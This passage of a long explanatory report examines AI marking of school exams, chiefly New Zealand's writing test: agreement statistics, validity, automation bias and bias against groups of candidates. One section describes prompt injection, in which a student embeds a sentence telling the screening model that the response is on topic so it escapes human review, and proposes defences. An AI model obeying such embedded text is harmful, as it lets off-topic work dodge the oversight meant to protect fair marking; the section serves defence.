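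NZQA could test the calculation by having people mark a random sample of the scripts they would not normally read. Dong and Darr recommend adding 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen scripts to future checks. Without this random sample, NZQA has good information about the scripts it expected to be difficult but much less about the rest.

In 2025, NZQA had people check scripts within 1.5 score points of the pass boundary. If those points correspond to marks out of 32, and the standard deviation is 1.7, a script just outside that range would have had nearly a one in five chance of a different result from a human marker.

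### What happens when markers see the machine's mark

All the human marking in New Zealand's first three live sittings was blind. Agreement between the human and AI marks is therefore informative, because the human markers scored independently of the AI.

An examiner who sees the engine's score of 2 first may give a 2 to a response that she would otherwise have given a 3. The description of a 2 may then seem to fit, or she may assume that the engine has detected an error she missed. Agreeing is also quicker, especially if changing a mark means writing a justification. Psychologists call the influence of a first number "anchoring", and excessive trust in a machine's advice "automation bias".

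Since NZQA's markers worked blind, their marks can't show how much a visible score would sway them. NZQA could find out with an experiment on old scripts, which wouldn't affect anyone's result:

1. Take several hundred responses that senior examiners have already marked carefully.
2. Assign markers at random to three groups. One group works blind, another sees a machine mark that is one too high, and the third sees one that is one too low.
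3. Compare the average marks that the groups give to the same responses.

The marks shown to the second and third groups differ by two. If markers ignore them, the two groups' own average marks should be about the same. If the averages differ by 0.5, the visible mark has moved markers a quarter of the way towards it. Comparing both groups with the blind group would show whether high and low marks have equal influence. Most of the machine marks shown should be genuine, because markers would soon stop trusting an engine that was always wrong.

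Even modest deference to the machine's marks would distort an authority's agreement statistics. Suppose an engine gives 100 marks and markers who can't see them would disagree with 20, so agreement is 80%. If markers can see the marks and change only 10 of those 20, agreement rises to 90% although the engine hasn't improved. An authority that retrained its engine on the checked marks would also be treating the 10 unchanged ones as correct. This is a practical concern because NZQA uses marks from human checking for retraining.

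### Whether to check fewer borderline scripts

Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could check fewer scripts near the cut score, or let markers review the machine's scores there instead of marking blind. They argue that human and machine scores now agree well enough to consider either change. Blind marking of 10,000 scripts takes a lot of experienced markers' time, and some of that time might be better used elsewhere, including on the random sample.

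The published evidence for the change is still thin. The review gives agreement figures only for all the human-marked scripts together. It doesn't report agreement on borderline scripts separately, or how often the human mark changed a pass to a fail or a fail to a pass. Exact agreement was about 80% on a single element but only 40% on the total for one piece of writing, and about 15% of those totals differed by more than one mark. A difference of that size can decide whether a student near the cut score passes, though it has little effect on one who passes easily.

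Checking fewer scripts also carries different risks from ending blind marking. NZQA already has the data to decide how many borderline scripts to check. For each distance from the cut score, it can count how often blind human marking reversed the result, and stop checking where the rate falls below a limit it has published in advance. If human markers almost never reverse a result two marks from the cut score, there is little reason to keep checking those scripts.

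Ending blind marking is riskier because it could hide the errors NZQA would need to see to know whether the change had worked. It would also weaken the evidence that each borderline student got an independent human judgement. Under the ICO's draft, a check could still be meaningful if the marker had seen the machine's mark, provided they really assessed the response and could change the mark, but that would be harder to prove.

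A better compromise is for the marker to record her own mark before seeing the machine's. If the two differ by more than an agreed amount, she looks at the response again or passes it to a senior marker. This keeps her judgement independent, and the comparison can still reveal her mistakes. It saves less time than simply confirming the machine's mark, because she has to mark every response herself.

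### Text that could manipulate the flags

Dong and Darr also warn that a student might try to influence the language model that flags responses for human marking. Such a model reads instructions and ordinary text in the same form, so a student could add a sentence saying that the response is on topic and needs no flag, a technique called prompt injection. If this worked, an off-topic response could avoid a human marker, and the scoring engine might still give it marks for good grammar and organisation.

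In September 2025, NZQA told a member of the public that prompt injection didn't affect the vendor's scoring engine because the engine had learned from human marks. The claim is also plausible for the 2026 scoring model, which outputs numbers and doesn't follow instructions. But it doesn't cover the screening model, which chooses scripts for people to check, so the pipeline could still be open to manipulation at that step.

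Dong and Darr thought students were unlikely to know how the screening worked, but their published review now describes it. They also couldn't tell whether the screening would catch a student who copied out the question or the marking criteria, because that text is on topic but isn't a real answer.

Ordinary software could catch some of these cases by comparing each response with the question and the published criteria. NZQA could also plant test responses that contain hidden instructions and count how many the screening model misses. Checking a random sample would help too, because nothing a student writes can affect whether their script is picked. A suspicious sentence should send the script to a person, not lower its mark automatically, because a student writing a blog post about AI might quote such an instruction innocently.

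## How much evidence of accuracy is needed before first use

People check only some of the scripts in a live sitting, so an examination authority needs good reason beforehand to trust the machine's marks on the rest. Most of the published evidence concerns agreement with human markers. That evidence is necessary but not sufficient, because a machine can agree with human markers and still measure the wrong thing.

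### What a mark has to measure

In testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a mark as a measure of a particular skill. A valid writing test gives higher marks for better writing, not for length alone.

The marks from an engine that only counts words might agree fairly well with an examiner's, because stronger writers tend to write more in a timed test. But a candidate who made her case in 200 good words would lose marks, and once candidates found out how the engine worked, they would pad their answers and the agreement would disappear.

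An old objection to essay-scoring engines is that they can match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite research going back to 1999 that found this. They looked for a similar pattern in three recent language models, using 33 measures of a text's surface, such as sentence complexity and spelling errors. The models' combined marks were reliably related to 20 of the measures, and human marks to only five. Part of that gap arises because averaging several models' marks reduces random variation, which makes any relationship clearer. The pattern also did not appear at one of the three universities. Still, an agreement figure alone would not have revealed the difference.

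Agreement remains necessary because skilled examiners' marks are usually the best available estimate of how good a response is. If an engine often disagrees with them, either it measures something else or the human marks are too inconsistent to test it against, and the authority can't safely use it in either case. The exception is an engine meant to improve on human marking. Williamson lists this as one possible aim, along with predicting, complementing and replicating human marks, and notes that each aim calls for different evidence. Agreement with human marks can't prove an authority's claim that its engine marks better than people.

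Williamson also argues that the evidence should be stronger when the stakes are higher and when AI has more influence on the result. It should come from the same qualification, with similar candidates and types of question. Good results on a New Zealand writing test are therefore weak evidence that AI can score A-level history essays accurately.

### How quadratic weighted kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of responses that get the same mark from both markers. It ignores luck, and it counts a difference of three marks as no worse than a difference of one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems:

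QWK = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of responses that the human marked *i* and the machine marked *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. It equals the number of responses the human marked *i* times the number the machine marked *j*, divided by the total number of responses. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the square of the difference between the two marks, so one two-mark difference counts as much as four one-mark differences.

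Here are ten invented responses:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The markers differ by one mark on responses 4 and 9, so the squared differences add up to 2. If we shuffled the machine's marks among the responses at random, the squared differences would add up to 14.2 on average. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/14.2, or 0.86.

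Now suppose that both markers give five 2s and five 3s, and again disagree on two responses. Exact agreement is still 80%, but shuffling the marks would give squared differences totalling only 5 on average, so QWK falls to 0.6. If both markers give nine 3s and one 2, but give the 2 to different responses, exact agreement is still 80% and QWK is −0.11. The machine has missed the only weak response and marked down a good one, which the percentage does not show.

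Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on how widely the marks are spread as well as on how often the markers disagree. QWKs from different exams are therefore hard to compare, and a minimum QWK for scoring engines, such as 0.7, means little unless the spread of marks is also known.

### New Zealand's results in May 2026

Dong and Darr compared human and machine marks for 32,406 pieces of writing from New Zealand's May 2026 sitting. Marks for single elements matched exactly 79.6% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.763. Totals out of 16 matched exactly only 40.1% of the time but were within one mark 84.5% of the time, with a QWK of 0.872.

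The engine matches a smaller share of totals than of individual marks, yet its QWK is higher for totals. Exact agreement falls because a total combines four marks, each of which can be wrong. If the errors were unrelated, all four marks would match in 0.796⁴ of cases, or 40%. The observed figure for totals is almost exactly the same, but this is partly luck, since errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave the total correct.

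QWK is higher for totals than for single marks because totals are much more spread out. Human totals had a standard deviation of 2.29 and machine totals 2.44, and their averages were 0.29 apart. Unrelated totals with these figures would have an average squared difference of 2.29² + 2.44² + 0.29², or about 11.3. The typical real difference was 1.20 marks, or 1.44 when squared, so QWK is 1 − 1.44/11.3, or 0.87. The engine puts scripts in roughly the right order, but its totals are often a mark out.

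The 79.6% is also less impressive than it looks. According to Dong and Darr's counts, human markers gave about 74% of the pieces a 3 for content. A machine that gave every piece a 3 would therefore have agreed with them about 74% of the time, though its QWK would be zero. The real engine agreed with them about 83% of the time.

The same counts show that the engine often disagreed with human markers at an important boundary, between 2 (weak) and 3 (sufficient) for content. Of the 4,081 pieces that human markers gave a 2, the engine gave 38% a 2 and 52% a 3. Some of the human 2s were probably too harsh, and a second marker might also have given a 3. But if passing requires a minimum mark for content, as it did in 2023, NZQA should find out how many of the engine's 3s a senior examiner would support.

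None of these figures estimates how the engine performs on all scripts, because NZQA chose the sample for human marking from flagged, extreme and borderline cases. We can't tell whether this selection raised or lowered the figures. Difficult scripts should lower agreement. A sample full of borderline scripts has a narrow spread of scores, which lowers QWK, as Dong and colleagues point out in the first review. But extreme scripts widen the spread and raise QWK.

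Selection also makes it hard to tell whether the engine is improving:

| Sitting | Scripts compared | Exact agreement per element | QWK per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | About 35,000 students' scripts | 69.7% | 0.615 |
| May 2025 | Near the cut score | 79.7% | 0.717 |
| September 2025 | Chosen using another engine's scores | 72.7% | 0.762 |
| May 2026 | Flagged, extreme and borderline | 79.6% | 0.763 |

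Between the two 2025 sittings, exact agreement fell and QWK rose, so whether the engine improved depends on the measure. Also, only the first two rows merge marks of 0 and 1. The worst figures come from the 2024 pilot, which had the broadest sample. NZQA has retrained the model since then, so these figures probably understate its current accuracy, but no later sample is broad enough to show by how much.

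### Three skills or one?

A writing test that reports separate marks for content, language and structure is meant to measure three different things. In May 2026, the engine's rounded marks for these elements correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean that they ranked the scripts identically. The human marks correlated at 0.61 to 0.63. Marks for accuracy correlated less closely with the other three, at 0.57 to 0.60 for the engine and 0.42 to 0.48 for human markers.

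The engine's three marks for a piece all seem to reflect one overall judgement of its quality. The total might still be about right, but a candidate with good ideas and very poor structure would get similar marks for both, and feedback based on those marks would not tell her what to work on. She could also reach a minimum mark for structure without having earned it.

A reasonable defence of the engine is that human marks contain random error, which makes any two sets of them look less related than the underlying skills are. If two people's marks for the same element had a correlation of 0.7, the standard correction would divide the human figure of 0.62 by 0.7 to give 0.89, close to the machine's figure. An engine trained on thousands of human marks learns something like the average marker's view and leaves out much of the random error, so we should expect its marks to be more closely related.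 Rounding also contributes, since the correlations before rounding were 0.79 to 0.90.

I find the defence plausible but incomplete. When one person gives all three marks, her general opinion of the script can influence all of them, so part of the human correlation may be an error that the engine has learned. The engine's correlations were also lower in May 2025, at 0.81 to 0.83, and have since risen more than the human ones. Dong and Darr recommend investigating this.

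An experiment could show whether the engine measures separate skills, which correlations can't. NZQA could shuffle the paragraphs of some well-organised pieces. The mark for structure should then drop sharply, and the mark for accuracy should hardly move. If the marks for content and language fell as far as the mark for structure, the engine would not be measuring separate skills. A second test could use pieces that senior examiners agree are uneven. Dong and Darr suggest adding such examples to the training data.

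### How well people agree

Human marking is a much less reliable standard than candidates tend to assume. In Estonia's school-leaving exam, two people mark each essay blind, and a third is brought in if their marks differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker in 2024. Of the 96 candidates who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score, though people who appeal are more likely than others to have been marked too low.

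In England, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* attributed those resits to who had marked the paper. The August 2026 research behind the story suggests that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. An earlier calculation in FE Week helps explain why the numbers are so large. Ofqual's reliability measure implied that about 61% of GCSE English grades were "definitive", meaning the grade a senior examiner would have given. On that basis, about 46,810 of the 120,026 candidates with a grade 3, one below a standard pass, had doubtful grades. Roughly half of them should have got a 4 and avoided a resit, and the other half a 2. Headlines cover the first group, but an authority comparing human and machine marking has to count both, as well as the candidates who passed by mistake.

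NZQA (2025) used a looser baseline, comparing the roughly 80% agreement on results in its 2024 pilot with two figures for human marking: 87% for check marking of end-of-year exams and 75% for moderation of assessments marked in schools. Neither figure comes from the Writing test, and those assessments may be easier or harder to mark. If the checkers could see the original marks, the 87% is also too high for a fair comparison. Some of the 80% agreement would also occur by chance. If people and the machine each passed 60% of candidates at random, they would agree on 52% of results.

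Dong and colleagues put typical agreement between two people on a single element at a QWK of about 0.6, citing published research and a trial of 3,821 essays for a different New Zealand test. They conclude that the engine agrees with people better than people agree with each other. This is probably true, but it doesn't make the engine a better marker than an expert. If each human mark is the consensus plus a random error, two people's marks differ because both contain errors. An engine that always gave the consensus mark would differ from a person only because of that person's error, so its average squared difference would be half as large. A good engine should therefore beat the human figure, and one that only equals it is about as far from the consensus as an ordinary marker. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that all the markers share.

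A proper baseline requires two people to mark the same scripts blind, with a senior examiner's mark as the reference. The authority can then see how often a person and the engine each differ from the senior mark, and whether they do so on the same scripts.

### What current language models can do

Much of the scepticism about machine marking comes from tests of older software, and even some research from 2026 uses models well behind the newest. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash mark essays from Estonian trial exams, with written criteria but no marked examples. For the younger students, most models' totals usually fell within the range of the two human markers' scores. For the older students, GPT-4.1's marks were too high by nearly 5 points out of 27. A simpler statistical system did as well or better on punctuation and spelling.

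*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports much better results from newer models. Two examiners had independently marked 32,534 answers to mock GCSE questions in English, maths and science, some of them handwritten. The models received only the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. In English, GPT-5.5's average QWK with the two examiners was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash slightly exceeded the agreement between examiners in maths, and Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded it in science. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

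These are strong results for general models with no special training, but the English figures come from 899 answers to eight questions. The researchers work for Medly AI, the company that wrote the mock exams, and they report the best of many models in each subject, which slightly inflates the results. Models also differed in how harshly they marked. Claude Opus 4.8 was close to neutral on the English essays, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest, so changing to another model from the same company could move candidates across a cut score.

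Corsi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 on 761 psychology assignments from three universities. All three models pulled marks towards the middle. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models' combined marks were nearly 12 points too high for work that people had given less than 50, and nearly 12 too low for first-class work. Giving the models the full marking criteria did not improve any model's marking.

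| Study | Models | Work marked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karjus and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,545 Estonian trial exam essays | 36% to 68% of totals within the human range |
| Fox and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and others | 32,534 GCSE mock answers | Best QWK in English 0.75, against 0.65 between examiners |
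| Corsi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 761 university assignments | Best QWK from 0.35 to 0.62, depending on the university |

The last two studies tested models of much the same generation, so the type of work being marked probably explains much of the difference in their results. A GCSE mark scheme sets out what earns each mark, while university criteria leave more to judgement. Corsi and colleagues also had only one agreed human mark per assignment, so they couldn't measure how closely two human markers would have agreed on the same work. Findings also differ on whether AI marks too high or too low. Corsi and colleagues' models marked too low on average, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research that found the reverse.

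An authority therefore can't choose a model based on somebody else's results. It also can't treat a second model as an independent second marker. The three models Corsi and colleagues tested, each from a different company, all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated.

### A staged pilot and a refusal

If machine scoring had failed in the 2024 trials, or if the in-house model had failed during the year it ran in the background, NZQA would have lost time and money without any student losing a certificate.

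These early stages also uncovered faults that had little to do with the scoring model. Dong and colleagues found six essays from May 2025 on which the in-house model and the human marker differed by more than two marks. An earlier step in the process had cut off part of each essay before the model received it. A laboratory test on clean text would have missed this, so a pilot should run the whole scoring pipeline. It should also use scripts the model has never seen, since a model may do unusually well on its training data. The first review had to assume that NZQA had used unseen scripts.

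Australia planned to use software to score the writing part of NAPLAN, the national tests for children in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9, but abandoned the idea in 2018. ACARA, which runs the tests, had published a study in 2015 in which several engines matched human markers on persuasive essays. The teachers' union in New South Wales then commissioned a critique from Les Perelman, an American writing scholar who had long opposed essay-scoring software.

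One objection was that the evidence was too narrow. NAPLAN students also write stories, and an engine that can mark a 14-year-old's argument may not be able to mark an eight-year-old's narrative. The objection was a good reason to wait, but ACARA could have addressed it with a larger trial, as NZQA later did for its own test.

Perelman's deeper objection to the validity of machine scoring was that engines don't understand what they read, so they reward length and impressive words. He had helped to build a program that produced grammatical nonsense, and some engines gave that nonsense high scores. Supporters of machine scoring can reply that children don't write like that program, that people can check strange scripts, and that engines have changed a great deal since. These points are fair, and they give an authority a reason to run the nonsense test on its own engine.

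Critics also feared that teachers would teach children to write for the machine. I think this is the hardest objection to answer with a pilot. The students in New Zealand's 2024 trials expected people to mark their work, so only live use can show what happens once students and teachers know that software gives the first mark. NZQA could check for this problem by comparing human and machine marks on a random sample of scripts at every sitting. If responses became longer or wordier, and the machine's marks rose while the human marks stayed the same, students would be learning to write for the machine.

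Supporters of AI marking had promised faster results and more consistent marking, and by refusing to use it, Australia gave up the chance to find out whether they were right. Australia was also more cautious than New Zealand, even though its test doesn't affect whether a child gets a certificate and New Zealand's can. But New Zealand had better evidence when it decided, and having people mark borderline scripts reduced the harm from mistakes.

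### Setting the standard in advance

An authority should set the required accuracy before it sees the results, because almost any figure can look acceptable afterwards. The most useful standard is whether a senior examiner would have changed a pass to a fail, or a fail to a pass, less often than with ordinary human marking. The authority should then check agreement on each element and each question, because averages can hide large differences between them. In September 2025, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.625 for content in one task to 0.822 for language in another. Averages can also hide differences between groups of candidates.

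A random sample doesn't need to be very large. With 1,500 scripts, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Rare gross errors are harder to rule out. If people check 1,000 random scripts and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 165 candidates in a sitting of 55,000.

Evidence from earlier sittings covers only earlier questions, so people should mark a few hundred random responses to each new question before the authority releases any results. If the engine misses the standard on a question, people have to mark every response to it, so the authority needs enough markers available.

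## Equity between groups of candidates

An engine can have good overall accuracy because it marks most candidates well, yet still mark one group badly. An authority therefore has to compare groups before it uses an engine, which requires deciding what equal treatment means. There are at least three plausible definitions, and an engine can satisfy one while failing another.

### Three meanings of fair marking

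Call the machine's mark *M*, the human mark *H*, and the quality of the response, judged correctly against the mark scheme, *Q*. For two groups of candidates, A and B, fair marking could mean:

- **Equal average marks:** the average of *M* is the same in A and B.
- **Equal agreement with human markers:** *M* matches *H* equally often in A and B.
- **Equal marks for equally good work:** at every level of *Q*, the average of *M* is the same in A and B.

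Equal average marks between groups are easy to check but a poor aim for an exam. If one group has had worse teaching, its answers may be weaker, and a scoring engine could then equalise the averages only by giving different marks to work of the same quality. A difference in averages is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove bias.

Candidates should receive equal marks for equally good work. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes a similar test, in which students who truly deserve a high score are equally likely to get one whatever their group. Nobody can observe the deserved mark directly, so authorities usually substitute human marks, which means they are testing whether the AI agrees with human markers.

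Suppose 100 candidates from the north of a country and 100 from the south answer a history question. In each group, 60 answers deserve a 3 and 40 deserve a 2. Human markers wrongly give ten of the southern answers that deserve a 3 a mark of 2 because they contain dialect phrases, which the mark scheme doesn't penalise. An engine trained on marks like these learns to mark down answers with dialect phrases too.

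| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that deserve a 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers that human markers give a 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Answers that the engine gives a 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Engine's agreement with human markers | 90% | 90% |

In each group, the engine scores five answers higher than the human markers do and five lower, so agreement is equal. The gap between north and south is 0.1 of a mark whether people or the engine do the marking. Comparisons with human marks therefore show no problem, even though the south gets ten fewer 3s for work of the same quality.

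To catch this, an authority needs evidence that doesn't come from ordinary marking. Senior examiners who know the dialect could re-mark a sample blind. The authority could also take real answers, change only the dialect phrases, and run both versions through the engine. Whether the two versions are equally good depends on the exam's criteria. If the mark changes in a history exam, the engine is scoring wrongly. In a test of formal written English, some of the change may be right, because the mark scheme rewards standard grammar.

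### New Zealand's subgroup results

NZQA's outside reviewers compared students by gender, by ethnicity and by their school's Equity Index, which estimates how much socioeconomic barriers hold back the school's students. They did not compare students by disability or first language.

In May 2026, the in-house engine gave exactly the same mark as the human marker 80.7% of the time for Māori students and 79.1% for other students. The rate was 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. Dong and Darr concluded that the engine largely reproduced patterns already present in the human marks and did not introduce a large new disparity.

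They also report how far apart the groups' average marks were under each kind of marking. Māori students, Pacific students and students at schools with more barriers had lower averages under both. Subtracting the human gap from the machine gap shows how much further behind they fell when the engine did the marking:

| Gap that widened | Week 1, first piece | Week 1, second piece | Week 2, first piece | Week 2, second piece |
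|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori and non-Māori | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Pacific and non-Pacific | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| Moderate and fewer barriers | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| More and moderate barriers | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| More and fewer barriers | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.055 |

Every difference is below 0.06 of a mark, but all 20 go the same way. The differences are far from independent. The last row is the sum of the two above it, apart from rounding. The same students generally wrote both pieces in a given week, and a Pacific student at a school with many barriers counts in several rows. The table is therefore closer to a few comparisons than to 20, and the chance of them all going the same way is much higher than the one in a million it would be for 20 independent coin tosses.

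However, the pattern recurs. When the reviewers tested the same engine on scripts from September 2025, 17 of the 20 gaps were wider under machine marking, by up to 0.13. In Dong and colleagues' figures for May 2025, at least 16 of 20 were wider, by up to 0.108. A small but fairly consistent widening over three sittings is hard to attribute to chance.

How much the gap matters depends on its unit, which neither review states. It could be measured in the average mark for one element, out of 4, or in the total for a piece, out of 16. The human gaps in May 2025 reached 1.28, which is implausibly large for a single element whose marks had a standard deviation of about 0.75, so that review probably used totals. It is unclear whether the August review did the same. If it used totals, the two largest figures in the table add up to about a tenth of a mark out of 32 over both pieces, and the 0.055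 taken alone could be due to chance. If it used element averages, they add up to nearly four-tenths of a mark, and chance is a poor explanation.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of students are on each total near the cut score. Among 5,000 students at the schools with the most barriers, a downward shift of a tenth of a mark would turn about 24 passes into fails, and a shift of four-tenths would turn nearly 100. Human marking near the expected cut score would catch many of these.

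Part of the widening may occur because the engine spread all candidates' marks further apart, regardless of group. Its totals for the second piece in week 2 were about 6% more spread out than the human ones, and exaggerating all differences between stronger and weaker scripts also exaggerates the differences between groups. But the gap between schools with more and fewer barriers grew by 25% on that piece, so the extra spread accounts for only about a fifth of the increase, unless random error in the human marks hides a bigger difference in spread.

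The choice of scripts could also hide some of the problem, because in 2026 NZQA used the engine's own scores to pick borderline scripts. If the engine marked some students so low that they fell well below the cut score, nobody would have re-marked their scripts, and those students would be missing from the comparison.

These findings do not show whether the human marks or the engine's were more accurate. If human markers had been too generous to disadvantaged students, a wider gap would be an improvement, though nothing in the reviews suggests that they were. The engine could also have copied an unfair gap from the human marks and widened it slightly. A senior panel's marks on a random sample from each group would help to settle this, as would the number of students in each group whose result a human marker reversed.

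The August review also appears to contain an error. Its agreement figures by school disadvantage are presented as results for May 2026 but cover 28,121 responses, while its comparison of average marks for the same groups and sitting covers 31,152. The three group sizes (6,159, 15,135 and 6,827) equal the totals for September 2025 in the review's appendix. Average agreement across the three groups is also about 73%, which matches the September figure rather than the 80% for May. The most likely explanation is that someone pasted in the September rows. If so, the published evidence contains no agreement figures by disadvantage for the engine's first live sitting. The comparison of average marks is unaffected.

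### Why an engine might widen a gap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, explain how a scoring engine can widen a gap it learned from people. They studied answers to the California Science Test by English learners and fluent speakers. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. High-scoring answers by English learners made up only 3.76% of the learners' answers and less than 1% of all answers. The model could get nearly all of them wrong with little increase in its average error, and it tended to learn what a strong answer looks like from fluent speakers' answers.

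They measure the effect by comparing how often each group gets a high score. In an invented example, human markers give a high score to 30% of fluent speakers and 10% of learners, while the engine gives one to 31% and 7%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 24. To reduce the bias, they have a language model rewrite strong answers in the kind of English that learners use, and add these to the training data. They report that this reduced the bias about as much as collecting more real answers would have done.

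New Zealand's retraining could have the same problem. NZQA takes more scripts from the top and bottom of the mark range, which helps with rare marks, but strong scripts from small groups will still be scarce. Fan (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, reports that DeBERTa-v3, the model family NZQA uses, scored strong second-language writers too low. This is slight evidence, since Fan was writing from a high school and used different essays, but NZQA could easily repeat the test on its own scripts.

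#### First language

The largest recent test of bias by first language is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed further trained Gemma 3, an open model, on 480 marked essays, then ran it on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed every essay in a low, medium or high band.

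Among essays that human raters placed in the same band, the model gave higher scores to those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. The model moved 51% of the European group's low-band essays up to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

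Overall agreement rates almost completely hide how differently the model scored German and Japanese speakers. It gave the same band as human raters to 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers', so it appears slightly more accurate for the Japanese group. But among essays that human raters had put in the high band, it gave the same band to 86% of those by German speakers and only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. When it was wrong, it mostly scored German speakers too high and Japanese speakers too low.

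Gayed ruled out unequal training data as the explanation for the scoring differences between language groups. The model was trained on about as many essays by Korean speakers (56) as by Spanish speakers (52), yet it scored the first group low and the second high. Gayed left open whether the model reacts to features of a writer's first language that shouldn't affect the score, or whether the three bands are too coarse and German speakers' high-band essays may really have been better than Japanese speakers'.

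His own data somewhat favour the second explanation. Ranking the languages by how generously the model scored their speakers gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how many essays human raters put in the high band, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers, who aren't in the European group, ranked high on both. Coarse bands would produce this pattern, but so could a biased model that had learned to associate the English of high-scoring groups with quality. Human scores on the full scale would distinguish the two explanations, but the public data don't include them.

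Experiments that change only the wording avoid this problem. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) constructed 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then added grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing without changing the content. Both models gave the altered essays lower marks, even when told to ignore style. The effects ranged from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. The upper figure is probably inflated, because artificial answers vary less than real ones, which makes the standard deviation smaller. Even the lower figure would be serious in a history exam, though part of the drop would be correct in a writing exam, where the quality of the language is being assessed.

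A model can also often tell from an essay whether the writer is a native speaker. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, score American school essays and separately guess whether each writer was a native speaker. When it made a guess, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, so removing names from scripts doesn't hide whether English is a candidate's first language. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had recognised them as such. This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, because essays with the most obvious signs of a second language may simply be harder to score. The samples were also small, with 60 or fewer non-native writers on five of the six topics.

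Some engines show no such bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French certification essays, found no bias by gender or language in its main analysis or on a separate set of essays. A small language bias appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly. An authority should therefore check such essays separately, since an average over all scripts could hide a bias among them.

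#### Dialect and disability

The evidence on dialect is mostly indirect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged the writers of tweets in African American English less favourably, and usually became more biased when told the dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. These were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. Neither study involved exam scripts, so the findings justify testing a scoring engine built on a language model for dialect bias but can't be used to predict how large that bias will be.

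There is very little research on disability. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compared an engine that received only the essay with one that also received details about the student. Students with disabilities were among those whose marks the second engine inflated most. Even higher marks are a problem, because a mark that goes up because of a label no longer measures the writing, and a different model could just as easily lower it.

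That finding does not cover dyslexic candidates scored by an engine that receives only their text. Williamson notes that an engine more sensitive than human markers to spelling and grammar could give some groups marks that are relatively too low. Dyslexic candidates are an obvious example, particularly if spelling errors lower their marks for content as well as accuracy. To test for this, an authority could correct the spelling in a sample of their scripts and have the engine score both versions. The accuracy mark should rise without changing the content mark. Candidates who dictate to a scribe or to software need a separate check, because their text may differ from the scripts used to train the engine, with longer sentences and different errors.

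### Handwriting and smaller languages

Paper scripts add a source of error that typed ones don't. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), students wrote their answers as single capital letters in a table, which is about as easy as handwriting tasks get. When given the correct answers as context, the system marked only 0.58% of correct answers as wrong. Even so, 3 of 61 students would have got a worse grade, although all three errors came to light when students checked their results.

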